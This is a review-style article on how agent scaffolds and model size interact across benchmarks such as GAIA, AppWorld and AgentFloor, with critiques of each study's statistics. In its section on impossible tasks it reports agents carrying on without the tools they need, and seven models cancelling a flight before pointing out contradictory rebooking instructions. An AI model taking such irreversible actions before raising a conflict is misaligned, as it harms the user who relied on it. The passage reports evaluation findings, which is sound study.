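The paper is more useful for showing which tasks benefit from a scaffold, because comparing setups for the same model avoids most of these problems. However, with only 50 samples per dataset, the standard error is up to 7 points. Single agents tended to do best at question answering, summarisation and credit risk. Models without a scaffold remained competitive at sentiment analysis, stock prediction and picking out names in a text, where tools have little to do.

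### Four sizes of Qwen3 on the same questions

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* The first version of the paper tested four models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen3, on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its questions usually require searching the web, reading attached files or calculating. The results below are for models run without Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

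| Qwen3 model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Points added by tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 6.06% (10 questions) | 13.33% (22) | 7.3 |
| 8B | 6.06% (10) | 10.30% (17) | 4.2 |
| 14B | 7.27% (12) | 17.58% (29) | 10.3 |
| 32B | 9.70% (16) | 25.45% (42) | 15.8 |

Moving from 4B to 32B adds 3.6 points without tools and 12.1 points with them. This steepening doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Without tools, the 32B model gets 1.6 times as many questions right as the 4B model and fails 4% less often. With tools, it gets 1.9 times as many right and fails 14% less often.

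The 8B model is an exception to the pattern, scoring lower with tools than the 4B model. But the difference is only five questions and disappears in the other thinking modes, so it is probably noise. The 8.5-point increase in the gap between the smallest and largest models is also uncertain. If their four scores were independent, the increase would have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 19 points.

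A floor effect probably contributes as well. Without tools, some GAIA questions are practically impossible for models of any size, so a larger model has no advantage on them. One asks whether a route through the plots of land in an attached spreadsheet can visit each eligible plot once and return to the start. An 8B model without tools replied that it couldn't tell without the data. With tools, it read the file, wrote code to check the routes and answered correctly.

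That makes the steepening less surprising, but it is still real. On tasks like these, a model needs the scaffold for its ability to affect the result, and a model with a search tool still needs to be able to decide what to search for.

On GAIA, the 4B model with tools also beats the 32B model without them, by 13.33% to 9.70%. Giving the 4B model tools therefore helped more than making it eight times larger, so someone who could do only one should choose the tools. This comparison can't show whether the gains from size flatten once models have tools, because it varies both size and tools. With tools, the 32B model still scores 12 points higher than the 4B model, a larger gain than the scores without tools would suggest.

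### The revised comparison

A revised version of the paper has results for 8B and 32B models on five benchmarks. Besides GAIA, these are GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions; AIME, 60 problems from a mathematics competition; MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Żywot and colleagues used 200 questions from each of the last two. Subtracting the 8B model's score from the 32B model's gives the gain from size in percentage points:

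| Benchmark | No thinking, no tools | No thinking, tools | Thinking, no tools | Thinking, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 4.3 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | 8.6 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
| AIME | 3.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| MuSiQue | 3.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

On average, tools left the gain from size almost unchanged. The gain grew in four of the ten comparisons, shrank or reversed in five, and stayed the same in one. On AIME and GAIA it grew without thinking and shrank with thinking, while on GPQA the pattern was the opposite. Most of these changes amount to only a few questions. The five-point increase in the gain on AIME, for instance, comes from three problems.

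Adding tools reverses the ranking only on MuSiQue without thinking, where the 32B model leads by seven questions on its own but trails by five with tools. With thinking, it leads both with and without tools, so there is little reason to think the larger model is generally worse at using the tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, every score is between 1% and 6.5%, too low to say much about the effect of size.

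The revised results also weaken the case for steepening on GAIA. With tools and without thinking, the 32B model got 25 more questions right than the 8B model in the first version (42 against 17), but 9 more in the revised version (34 against 25). Changes to the scaffold, chance, or both could explain this. Whatever the cause, the difference between the two versions is larger than many of the effects that such experiments try to measure.

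Without thinking, both models scored lower on GPQA when they had tools. The 8B model fell from 44.9% to 39.9%, and the 32B model from 53.5% to 47.0%. Żywot and colleagues found cases in which a model used a wrong search result instead of the correct fact it had recalled, or gave up when a search returned nothing. A larger model has more correct knowledge to lose this way. With thinking, tools lowered the 8B model's score by 4.5 points but the 32B model's by only 1, which suggests that the larger model had become better at deciding when to ignore them.

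### A team of small models against one large model

The revised paper's main claim concerns a multi-agent system. One model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns parts of it to three sub-agents, one each for web search, writing code and reading files. The sub-agents don't communicate with each other. The orchestrator receives a short record of what has happened so far, which Żywot and colleagues call structured memory, instead of the whole conversation.

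With thinking enabled only in the orchestrator, the 8B system scores 23.0% on GAIA, the same as a thinking 32B model that uses the tools directly. It scores higher on AIME, 55.0% to 45.0%, and slightly lower on GPQA and MuSiQue. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* claims in its conference listing abstract that small systems "consistently outperform" much larger single agents. The revised paper has "can outperform", which fits these results better.

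The small model had a scaffold that the large one lacked, so neither wording is a claim about returns to size. This is clearest on AIME, where the thinking orchestrator stopped calling tools altogether, and removing the structured memory cut its score from 55.0% to 36.7%. Its lead over the 32B model therefore seems to come from how the scaffold organised its work. The 32B model might have gained just as much from the same scaffold.

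On GAIA, Żywot and colleagues did test the 32B model as the orchestrator. With thinking on for every model and 8B sub-agents, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8% and the 32B orchestrator 21.2%. With 32B models in every role, the score was 23.6%. Without tools, the thinking 32B model was 3 points ahead of the 8B model. These results are the paper's best evidence for a reversal, and they would fit the conclusion in the title of Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. But the 32B orchestrator's two deficits amount to six and two questions out of 165, so chance could easily explain them.

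The size of the sub-agents seems to matter even less. With a thinking 8B orchestrator, GAIA scores were 23.0% with 1.7B sub-agents, 23.0% with 8B and 23.6% with 32B. Without thinking, they were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Larger sub-agents barely improved the score once the orchestrator planned well. This supports Belcak and colleagues' argument that a large model adds little once something else has divided the work into simple pieces.

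One example, a question about what a character says in an online video, shows what the orchestrator contributes. With thinking off, the 8B orchestrator requested a video-analysis tool that didn't exist, got an empty reply, and repeated the request until it had used all 15 turns. With thinking on, it determined that there was no such tool and found the line with one web search. A better sub-agent would not have helped the first attempt, because the orchestrator never gave any sub-agent a task.

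Another experiment on GAIA shows how much the effect of model size depends on the scaffold. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) compares the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B in five arrangements with a baseline. From 4B to 14B, accuracy rose by 3.6 points in the baseline, 4.2 with a single agent and 8.4 in a "hybrid" multi-agent system. It fell by 1.8 points in a centralised system and by 6.6 in one where the agents debated. The 0.6B model never got more than 2.4% right.

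The drop in the debate system is less likely to be noise. The 14B model scored 7.9% and the 8B model 17.0%, a difference of about 15 questions. But this is the most extreme of many comparisons, so it could still be due to chance, and the 14B model scored 22.4% in both the single-agent setup and the baseline. The baseline scores are also far higher than those of the models without tools in the experiments by Żywot and colleagues, so the baseline probably had tools too. If so, the experiment compares one scaffold with another and cannot show the effect of adding a scaffold to a model that has none.

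### Scaffolds that help small models most

Other studies report scaffolds that help small models more than large ones. Whether these studies show flattening depends on whether the large models got the same scaffold and had room to improve.

Gray, Yotam and Udrea (2025), in *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation*, gave all their models the same scaffolds. The models translated 42 signal-processing functions from MATLAB, a language for numerical work, into VHDL, a language for describing circuits. A model wrote three candidate translations of each function, a repair stage fixed their syntax errors, and the surviving code then had to pass a test that it behaved like the original. Only the repair stage differed between the scaffolds.

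In the fixed workflow, the model received a long prompt full of expert advice, and the scaffold repeatedly ran a compiler and prompted the model for corrections. In the agent version, the model received a short prompt and chose when to run the compiler, look up similar code, or pass instructions to a fresh call that rewrote the code. A third version used the fixed workflow but added three retrieved examples to every prompt.

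| Share of functions | 8B | 30B | 235B | Gain from 8B to 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the final test, fixed workflow | 60.5% | 72.1% | 100% | 39.5 |
| Reached the final test, agent | 90.7% | 95.3% | 100% | 9.3 |
| Passed the final test, fixed workflow | 18.3% | 33.5% | 53.5% | 35.2 |
| Passed the final test, agent | 23.2% | 42.1% | 55.8% | 32.6 |
| Passed the final test, examples in every prompt | 16.9% | 19.5% | 58.1% | 41.2 |

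Measured by how many functions reached the final test, the large model's lead over the small one shrinks sharply in the agent version. The small model gained 30 points, but the 235B model gained nothing because it had already reached 100% in the fixed workflow. Easy tasks can make model sizes look alike. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* shows that small agents match larger ones on simple tasks but fall behind as search and coding tasks get harder.

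The scaffold only slightly reduced the gain from size on the final test, where pass rates were not near the maximum. The 235B model's lead over the 8B model fell from 35.2 points in the fixed workflow to 32.6 when both ran as agents, a difference of about one function. The larger model failed 43% less often than the smaller one in the fixed workflow and 42% less often as an agent. The scaffold got far more of the small model's code to compile, but most of that code still did the wrong thing.

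The 30B model gained most from the agent version, at 8.6 points, against 4.9 for the 8B model and 2.3 for the 235B model. Gray and colleagues infer that agent scaffolds help most in the middle of the range, where a model is capable enough to use the help but still needs it. However, the three models differ in architecture as well as size. The 8B model uses all its parameters for every token, while the 30B and 235B models are mixtures of experts that use only about 3B and 22B per token.

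Adding examples to every prompt had the opposite effect, widening the gap between the smallest and largest models by 6 points. It cut the 30B model's success from 33.5% to 19.5% but raised the largest model's from 53.5% to 58.1%. Gray and colleagues suggest that a large model can ignore irrelevant examples, while a smaller one needs the scaffold to keep them out of its prompt. They didn't test this explanation directly. At 235B, the version with examples in every prompt beat the agent by 2.3 points, but they caution that this could be random variation.

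All three versions are scaffolds, since even the fixed workflow runs a compiler and gives the model several tries. The study therefore compares changes to a scaffold: one slightly reduced the benefit of using a larger model, and the other increased it. It reports no score for a model that must translate a function in a single call.

### Three roles for an 8B model

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) starts from the mistakes that a small model, Qwen3-8B, made on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps that an agent controls by writing code. The model often called a function without reading its documentation, got the arguments wrong, and tried to guess the right ones. The failed attempts filled its input until it lost the login details it had obtained earlier, and it started looking for them again.

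The scaffold uses the same model in three roles. One instance summarises the history and copies login details and other important results word for word. A second acts as the main agent. A third corrects the agent's code using the documentation and the latest result. It never sees the history, so that it won't repeat the reasoning that led to the error.

The scaffold raised the success rate from 5.4% to 8.9%, or from 9 tasks to 15. A version of the model compressed to four bits per parameter went from 3.0% to 5.9%. McClendon and colleagues note that 8.9% exceeds the 7.1% that the AppWorld benchmark's developers reported for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, but that the difference, about three tasks, is not statistically significant.

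The 33B model didn't get the three-role scaffold, so this comparison again mixes model size with scaffolding. The 33B model is also a weak baseline, since Llama 3 70B scored 20.8% and GPT-4o 48.8% in the same set of published results. All three models had room to improve, but nobody knows how much they would have gained from the scaffold.

The 8B model's starting point may also have been unusually low. Another team tested the same model on the same benchmark without adding its own memory system and reported an average of 14.97% over four runs, well above the 8.9% that McClendon and colleagues got with their scaffold. McClendon and colleagues attribute the difference to the other team's repeated attempts, but averaging over several runs doesn't raise the expected score. The cause may instead be their own hardware limits or settings. To fit the model onto one 24 GB graphics card, they had to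 either cap its input at 12,000 tokens or compress the model. Some of the scaffold's gain may have come from offsetting such constraints.

It is hard to guess whether a large model would have gained less from this scaffold. Large models probably make fewer of the mechanical errors it repairs, which would tend to flatten returns to size. But the repairs help only if the model can do the rest of the task. At full precision, the 8B model completed none of the medium or hard tasks with or without the scaffold. With the scaffold, the compressed version's failures due mainly to wrong arguments fell from 29 to 15, while those due to reasoning or planning rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues think the scaffold exposed planning problems that earlier errors had hidden. A model that plans better could finish more tasks with the same repairs, which would steepen returns to size.

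### A coding agent built for a small model

The largest improvement comes from little-coder, a scaffold for small models that run on a user's own computer. In the blog post *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, itayinbarr compares it with Aider, a popular coding tool, on 225 programming exercises in six languages. Both used the same compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B. The model solved 19.11% of the exercises with Aider and an average of 45.56% over two runs with little-coder.

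Much of little-coder consists of restrictions. The file-writing tool blocks attempts to overwrite an existing file and returns an instruction to edit it instead. This happened at least once in 57% of the exercises. If the model reasons for more than 2,048 tokens, the scaffold cuts it off and makes it start on the solution. Other parts repair badly formatted tool calls, stop repetitive loops, and add short notes on tools and algorithms only when they seem relevant.

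The 26-point gap is too large to be noise. In one run, the model solved 69 exercises with little-coder that it failed with Aider, the standard scaffold, and the reverse happened on 11. Anyone who ranks models by their Aider scores will therefore underestimate this one.

The post also notes that the result beats several much larger models on Aider's public leaderboard, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But those models ran in Aider, a general scaffold, while the small model ran in little-coder, which was built around its weaknesses. The small model also had more time. Little-coder can take up to 20 turns per exercise, while Aider calls the model at most twice, once per attempt. On failed exercises, little-coder spent an average of 492 seconds and Aider 224.

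itayinbarr argues that standard scaffolds assume abilities that only the strongest models have, such as recovering from a destructive edit without help. If that is right, large models should gain less from little-coder, and returns to size would flatten. But large models can fail at editing files too. A reader replied to the post with an account of an experiment in which a different editing tool made large models' edits more successful. The restrictions might also get in a large model's way, since a strict limit on reasoning could hurt a model that uses long reasoning well. That could even produce a reversal.

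The only figures for different model sizes inside little-coder come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a command line. According to AI-Radar's *Qwen Models Challenge Giants on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, little-coder scored 24.6% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 9.2% with Qwen3.5-9B. So a larger model can still score much higher in a scaffold designed for small ones. It's unclear how much of the lead comes from size, because the 35B model also belongs to a newer generation and uses only about 3B parameters for each token. Without scores for the same two models in a standard scaffold, we also can't tell whether little-coder narrowed the gap.

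## One scaffold, many model sizes

The little-coder scores on Terminal-Bench cover only two models, too few to draw a curve, but several teams have run a wide range of sizes in a single scaffold. These experiments can't show flattening or steepening without scores from outside the scaffold. They can show a reversal, and several do, though it is harder to tell whether size caused it.

### Sixteen models on a ladder of tasks

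*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.27B to 32B parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-5, whose size is not public. Its 30 tasks are split evenly into six tiers. The first and easiest tier tests only instruction following, without tools. The second requires a single tool call, the third a chain of two calls in which one uses the other's result, the fourth a choice that depends on an intermediate result, and the fifth an answer that combines several sources that may conflict. The sixth and hardest tier requires a plan of roughly 8 to 12 calls under constraints that apply throughout.

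Every model got the same instructions and the same eight tools for working with a small test database. To pass, a run had to reach the right answer, make the required tool calls, and avoid mistakes such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. The whole study took 16,542 runs. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Overall | No tools | One call | Two-call chain | Branching | Several sources | Long plan |
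|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 29.2 | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.6 | 76 | 69 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.7 | 80 | 76 | 64 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 48.0 | 88 | 92 | 84 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.1 | 76 | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 42.7 | 72 | 88 | 56 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.2 | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 18.8 | 49 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
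| Gemma 4 4B | 46.0 | 68 | 96 | 76 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.9 | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 49.3 | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 |

Qwen3 gains 19 points from 0.6B to 14B but almost nothing from 14B to 32B. Although the two larger models have similar overall scores, the 32B model scores 20 points higher on branching tasks. It also does worse on two-call chains and the tier without tools, scoring 12 points lower on each.

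Mistral's Ministral 3 family improves from 3B to 8B, but the 14B model does worse than the 8B model on every tier and worse overall than the 0.6B Qwen3. Trouble with tool calls can't be the whole explanation, because the 14B model trails the 8B model by 26 points even without tools. It probably contributes, though, since the gap is 60 points on single tool calls. Karmakar and Chatterjee list this drop among the results they don't fully understand.

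Nvidia's 4B Nemotron also scored higher than the 26B Gemma at combining several sources, 36% to 32%. However, the two models come from different families, and their 95% confidence intervals (28–44% and 24–40%) overlap. Overall, Gemma leads by 11 points.

The published intervals are too narrow, so the evidence for Nemotron's win is even weaker than they suggest. In each tier, each open model ran five tasks, with five wordings of each task and five repeats of each wording, for a total of 125 runs. But the models ran at temperature 0, which makes them pick the most likely token every time, so the repeats mostly produced the same result. In 85 of the 96 combinations of open model and tier, the score is an exact multiple of 4%, as it would be if all five repeats of each prompt passed or failed together. The sample is therefore closer to 25 prompts than to 125 runs, and Nemotron's lead amounts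 to one of those 25 prompts.

On the hardest tier, no model is reliable. Eleven of the 16 open models never passed a run, and the best, Ministral 8B, passed 16% of its runs. With scores this close to zero, we can't tell much about the effect of size. The models do fail in different ways. GPT-5 gave up early in 63% of its runs, while Gemma 26B ran out of steps in 41% and called tools that don't exist in another 36%.

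Karmakar and Chatterjee emphasise that Gemma 26B matches GPT-5 overall. That tie depends on the tier without tools, where Gemma leads by 20 points. Without that tier, GPT-5 is about 3 points ahead. All of GPT-5's failures in the tier come from one task, where it summarised an incident in technical terms that the scoring program's keyword matcher didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that the scoring is sound because much smaller models pass the task. But a keyword matcher favours models that stick to the source's wording, and smaller models may do that more.

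### How prompts and settings reorder the models

Small changes to the prompt or settings can create or remove a reversal. The scores above are for Qwen3 with its thinking mode on. On two-call chains, the 8B, 14B and 32B models score 64%, 84% and 72% in this mode, so the largest does worse than the middle one. With thinking off, they score roughly 55%, 72% and 84%, rising with size. From the transcripts, Karmakar and Chatterjee infer that the 32B model didn't need to reason about such short chains and used up its output allowance by doing so. Turning thinking off barely changed scores on the other tiers with tools.

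On one of the long-planning tasks, which involves choosing a bundle of purchases, Ministral 8B failed all five runs because it made the right tool calls but then wrote its answer as text instead of calling the submission tool. When a sentence was added to the prompt saying that it must call the tool, Ministral, the smallest of the five models, passed all five runs. Gemma 26B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still failed every run with the added sentence because they went wrong earlier in the task.

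Doubling the number of steps GPT-5 could take raised its success on the same task from one run in nine to four in nine. It made no difference on the other nine tasks in the top two tiers, because GPT-5 stopped before it reached the limit.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also tried a prompt that divided the work into planning, execution and submission. All four models they tested did worse with it, especially the two small ones. Gemma 26B lost 5 points overall and Qwen3 32B lost 6, while Nemotron 4B lost 14 and Ministral 8B lost 33. Ministral followed an instruction not to call any tools while planning, then wrote an answer in prose and never reached the execution phase. Gemma 26B leads Ministral 8B by 5 points with the original prompt and by about 33 with this one, so the apparent value of a larger model depends heavily on the prompt.

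### Ten times the parameters for less than three points

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the flattest curve. Its benchmark, DDR-Bench, gives a model a database and tools to run queries and Python code, but no question to answer. A typical prompt just tells the model to start analysing a particular user, and the model decides what to investigate and when to stop. GPT-5 mini then checks how many of 2,058 known facts the model's findings support. The three databases contain hospital records, company accounts and readings from wearable sensors. The facts come from doctors' notes, company reports and surveys, none of which the model sees.

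Within the Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by less than 3 points, and a smaller model did better in several settings. Versions of the 7B and 14B models that accept longer inputs were not consistently better. The training generation seemed to matter more. The newer Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next models explored the hospital and company data for more rounds and reached higher accuracy on the sensor data, although they use only 4B and 3B parameters per token.

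Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that extra parameters do little for exploration unless the model was trained to act as an agent. They also measured how likely each model was to end its investigation after each round. This probability rose steadily for Qwen3 as it collected information, but went up and down for Qwen2.5. The result fits their explanation, but comparing the two generations doesn't fully separate training from size, because Qwen3-Next has 80B parameters and uses only a small fraction of them at a time.

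The benchmark may also hide some of the benefit of size. On the sensor data, every question has the same three possible answers (better, worse or unchanged), so random guessing would get a third of them right. The published scores range from 22% to 42%. If even the best models score only a little above chance, any benefit from size would be hard to detect.

Size mattered more in some other scaffolds. Liu, Yu and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3B of its 30B parameters per token, in four scaffolds. Averaged over the three databases, the 30B model led by 4.7 points in the basic ReAct loop, 3.8 in a multi-agent system, 6.9 with a memory component, and 13.5 when the scaffold made the model plan first. The large gap with planning comes almost entirely from the company accounts, where planning cut the 4B model's score from 41% to 14% and raised the 30B model's from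 42% to 48%. As in AgentFloor, planning instructions hurt a small model most. Similar scores across model sizes in one scaffold are therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter in others.

### Knowing when to stop

Success rates also don't measure what agents do when a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four public benchmarks and had three strong models solve them. They then removed the tools that all three had used, which left 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Annotators checked a sample and confirmed that 95% of it was impossible. They prompted each model to check first whether it had the tools it needed and to reply STOP if it didn't.

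| Qwen3.5 model | Parameters used per token | Success on the original tasks | Carried on with impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |
| 27B | 27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| 35B | 3B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| 122B | 10B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| 397B | 17B | 59.0% | 44.7% |

All five models succeed at almost the same rate on the original tasks, although the largest has 44 times as many parameters as the smallest. But the largest is much better at stopping when it should. Stopping can prevent mistakes and also save money, because the models used two to five times as many tokens when they carried on as when they stopped.

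Cheng and colleagues write that stopping improves monotonically with size in this family, but in their figures the 27B model does better than the 35B and 122B models. The two larger models use far fewer parameters per token than the 27B model, so total size may be the wrong measure. Ranking the models by parameters per token doesn't produce a smooth curve either.

They suspect that the models had memorised parts of these public benchmarks, which could also help explain why success is so flat. Their evidence is thin. They count the impossible tasks each model supposedly completed correctly, but each count equals the number of tasks the model carried on with, so the counts can't show how many answers were right.

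In the Llama 3.1 family, the rate of carrying on with impossible tasks rose by 29.3% from the 70B to the 405B model. Some of this increase may come from how the larger model worded its replies. When it called no tools, the 405B model explicitly refused in only 63–76% of runs, compared with 80–88% for the 70B model. In many of the other runs, it offered partial answers or suggestions, which count as carrying on even though the agent took no action. The largest Qwen3.5 model also carried on more often when it used its reasoning mode, in 44.7% of impossible tasks compared with 40.0% without reasoning, partly because it recommended outside services that the user could try. Reasoning made the 35B and 122B Qwen3.5 models about 15 points better at stopping.

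Being good at completing tasks doesn't seem to make agents good at recognizing when not to act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, generated 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for instance because a tool fails or two instructions conflict. Across 17 frontier models, agents acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should act and held back correctly in 59% of the tasks where they shouldn't. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

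A model that completed the first version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second, with an average correlation of −0.10. The data can't establish Liu, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that scaling up models won't solve the problem on its own, because most of the models' sizes are undisclosed and the models come from different developers and generations. The results show that a benchmark that measures only completed tasks can miss a large difference between two models.

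### When large models write too much

Long answers may explain some of the cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models without a scaffold on 1,485 questions from five standard tests. On 115 of the questions, models with up to 10B parameters beat those with at least 70B by an average of 28 points. Hakim then gave these 115 questions to three small and four large models with different prompts. With the standard prompt, the small models got 84.4% right and the large ones 40.2%. When asked for a brief answer, the small models fell to 81.3% and the large ones rose to 66.5%. With that prompt, the large models moved ahead on the school maths problems and one of the sets of science questions.

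Hakim concludes that large models make errors because they write too much. Much of the change could instead be regression to the mean. Hakim chose questions that large models had tended to get wrong and small models had tended to get right, so almost any new prompt should bring the two groups' scores closer together. A third prompt that changed something unrelated to length would have shown how much of the improvement came from brevity.

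The prompts also differed in more than length. On multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt asked for a letter, which is what the scoring program looked for, while the standard prompt didn't specify an answer format. The program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer, so a response cut off at the 512-token limit could fail even if its reasoning was correct. Two of the four large models, with 32B and 67B parameters, fall below Hakim's own threshold, and the 67B model is listed as a base version, which has had no training to follow instructions.

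The study is therefore weak evidence about how often verbosity causes reversals, though verbosity may well cause some. AgentFloor found a similar pattern in an agent, where Qwen3 32B did better on two-call chains with its thinking mode off. Long responses may also hurt an agent more than a model that answers one question, because each response can take up space in the input for later steps.

### How to tell whether a reversal is real

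Ministral's collapse at 14B is the largest of these reversals and a good case for testing the alternatives to size.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. The 14B model trails the 8B model by 36 points, and even if each of the 30 tasks counted as a single pass or fail, the standard error of that difference would be only about 12 points. Smaller gaps need far more data than most of these studies have. For two models that score near 50%, measuring the difference to within 5 points either way takes about 770 independent tasks per model. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this number, but repeating a prompt at temperature 0 adds almost no information. Scoring can also add noise. When Liu, Yu and colleagues scored the same DDR-Bench outputs five times, using a tenth of the data, one result varied by 2.9 points. Choosing the comparison in advance also helps, since anyone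 who searches through 96 scores will find a few surprising ones.

The two models should also differ in size and as little else as possible. That excludes comparisons across families, such as Nemotron 4B against Gemma 26B, and calls for caution when one model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Ministral meets this standard better than most, because all three sizes belong to one family and generation. The developer's technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), compares their base versions, before any training to follow instructions. Scores rise with size on all five tests in its main comparison. On trivia questions, for example, the 3B, 8B and 14B models score 59.2%, 68.1% and 74.9%. The 14B model didn't start out weaker, so the problem must have arisen later, either in the training that turned the base model into an assistant or in the way Karmakar and Chatterjee ran it.

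Software faults are a serious possibility. The program that runs a model puts each message into a template, which marks who is speaking and how to write a tool call. With the wrong template, a capable model can fail badly. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect this happened to the 24B Mistral Small, which scored 93% on single calls but 16% on two-call chains. A template that also garbled ordinary instructions could explain why Ministral 14B did badly even without tools. Running the same model with different software, or through the developer's own service, would show whether the collapse persists.

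Another possible cause is quantisation, storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran the open models with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and don't report the precision they used. Quantisation could explain the collapse only if it damaged the 14B model far more than the two smaller ones. Repeating the test at full precision would show whether quantisation was the cause.

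Someone has to read the failed runs to find mismatches in output format. AgentFloor counts a tool call only if the model puts it in the field reserved for tool calls, so a correct call written as ordinary text gets no credit. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded models that made this mistake in a preliminary check, but a model could pass the check and still make it later. Rescoring the runs with a more lenient program would show how many failures had this cause. Llama 405B's replies to impossible tasks could likewise be sorted by whether the agent took any action. These failures matter to people who use that scaffold, but they are poor evidence about the effect of model size if a small change to the prompt or the software removes them.

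The drop in score from Ministral 8B to 14B is too large to be chance, and differences between model families can't explain it, but the published results don't rule out a fault in the software, quantisation or output format. If those were ruled out, the 14B model would be worse than the 8B model at these tasks, though further training might fix that. Attributing the drop to size would still require similar drops in other families, and in AgentFloor, Qwen3 improves from 8B to 14B and Gemma 4 from 4B to 26B.

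## Models trained for agent work

Most of the models whose scores did not rise steadily with size had no special training for the tools and tasks in the tests. A larger model can score below a smaller one simply because it wasn't trained on the software or the command format. If that is the usual cause, giving every size the same training should make scores rise with size.

In *OS-Wizard*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4B, 9B and 27B parameters to operate scientific desktop software. Success did not rise steadily with size before training, but afterwards the larger models did better at every amount of training data.

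### How agent training works

The usual training method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. A strong model, the teacher, attempts many tasks, and a verifier discards the failed runs. The student model then learns to predict the teacher's thoughts and actions, one token at a time. It also sees the tool outputs, but they don't count towards its training loss. For OS-Wizard, teachers that included GPT-5.6 Sol produced 10,919 successful runs, which Liu and colleagues split into 54,938 training samples, roughly one per step.

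In reinforcement learning, the student attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward when it succeeds. *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which the student makes several attempts at each task. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.

Reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task has no difference to learn from if every attempt fails. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts gets at least one success in eight attempts on only 15% of tasks, while a model that succeeds on 10% does so on 57%. This favours larger models if they start out more capable, and is a good reason to begin with imitation, as the Klear team did. The size comparisons below all use models trained by imitation, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would widen the gaps.

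### The order of sizes before and after training

Liu and colleagues tested their models on ScienceBoard, whose tasks include displaying a protein structure and proving a theorem. With all the training data, the 27B model scored 64.1%, above the 59.8% reported for people. It scored 13.8 points higher than the 9B model, which scored 6.5 points higher than the 4B model, so the two smaller models scored about 50% and 44%. The gain per doubling of size was 5.6 points from 4B to 9B and 8.7 points from 9B to 27B, so it shows no sign of shrinking in this range.

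The models could barely do the tasks before training, so the lack of a consistent ordering by size at that stage means little. The untrained 27B model completed 10 of 169 tasks (5.9%), and a Qwen3.5 model with 397B parameters completed only 13. OS-Wizard is therefore good evidence that size matters once models have learned the software, but poor evidence that training can help larger models overtake smaller ones that really were better.

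More data would probably have widened the gap between the sizes, because the 4B model had largely stopped improving after training on most of the samples, while the two larger models were still improving. But more data can also make up for a smaller size. The 27B model scored 36.5% when trained on only 10,000 samples, less than the 4B model trained on the full set.

Larger models also scored higher after training in a second family. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFounder, a set of web research agents, by further pretraining Qwen3 models on synthetic agent data and then fine-tuning them on agent runs. Average accuracy was 20.4% at 1B parameters, 32.7% at 4B and 48.9% at 30B. The 30B model uses only about 3B parameters per token, fewer than the 4B model, so total size seems to matter. Su and colleagues don't report the two smaller models' scores before this training, so we can't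 tell whether the training changed the ranking.

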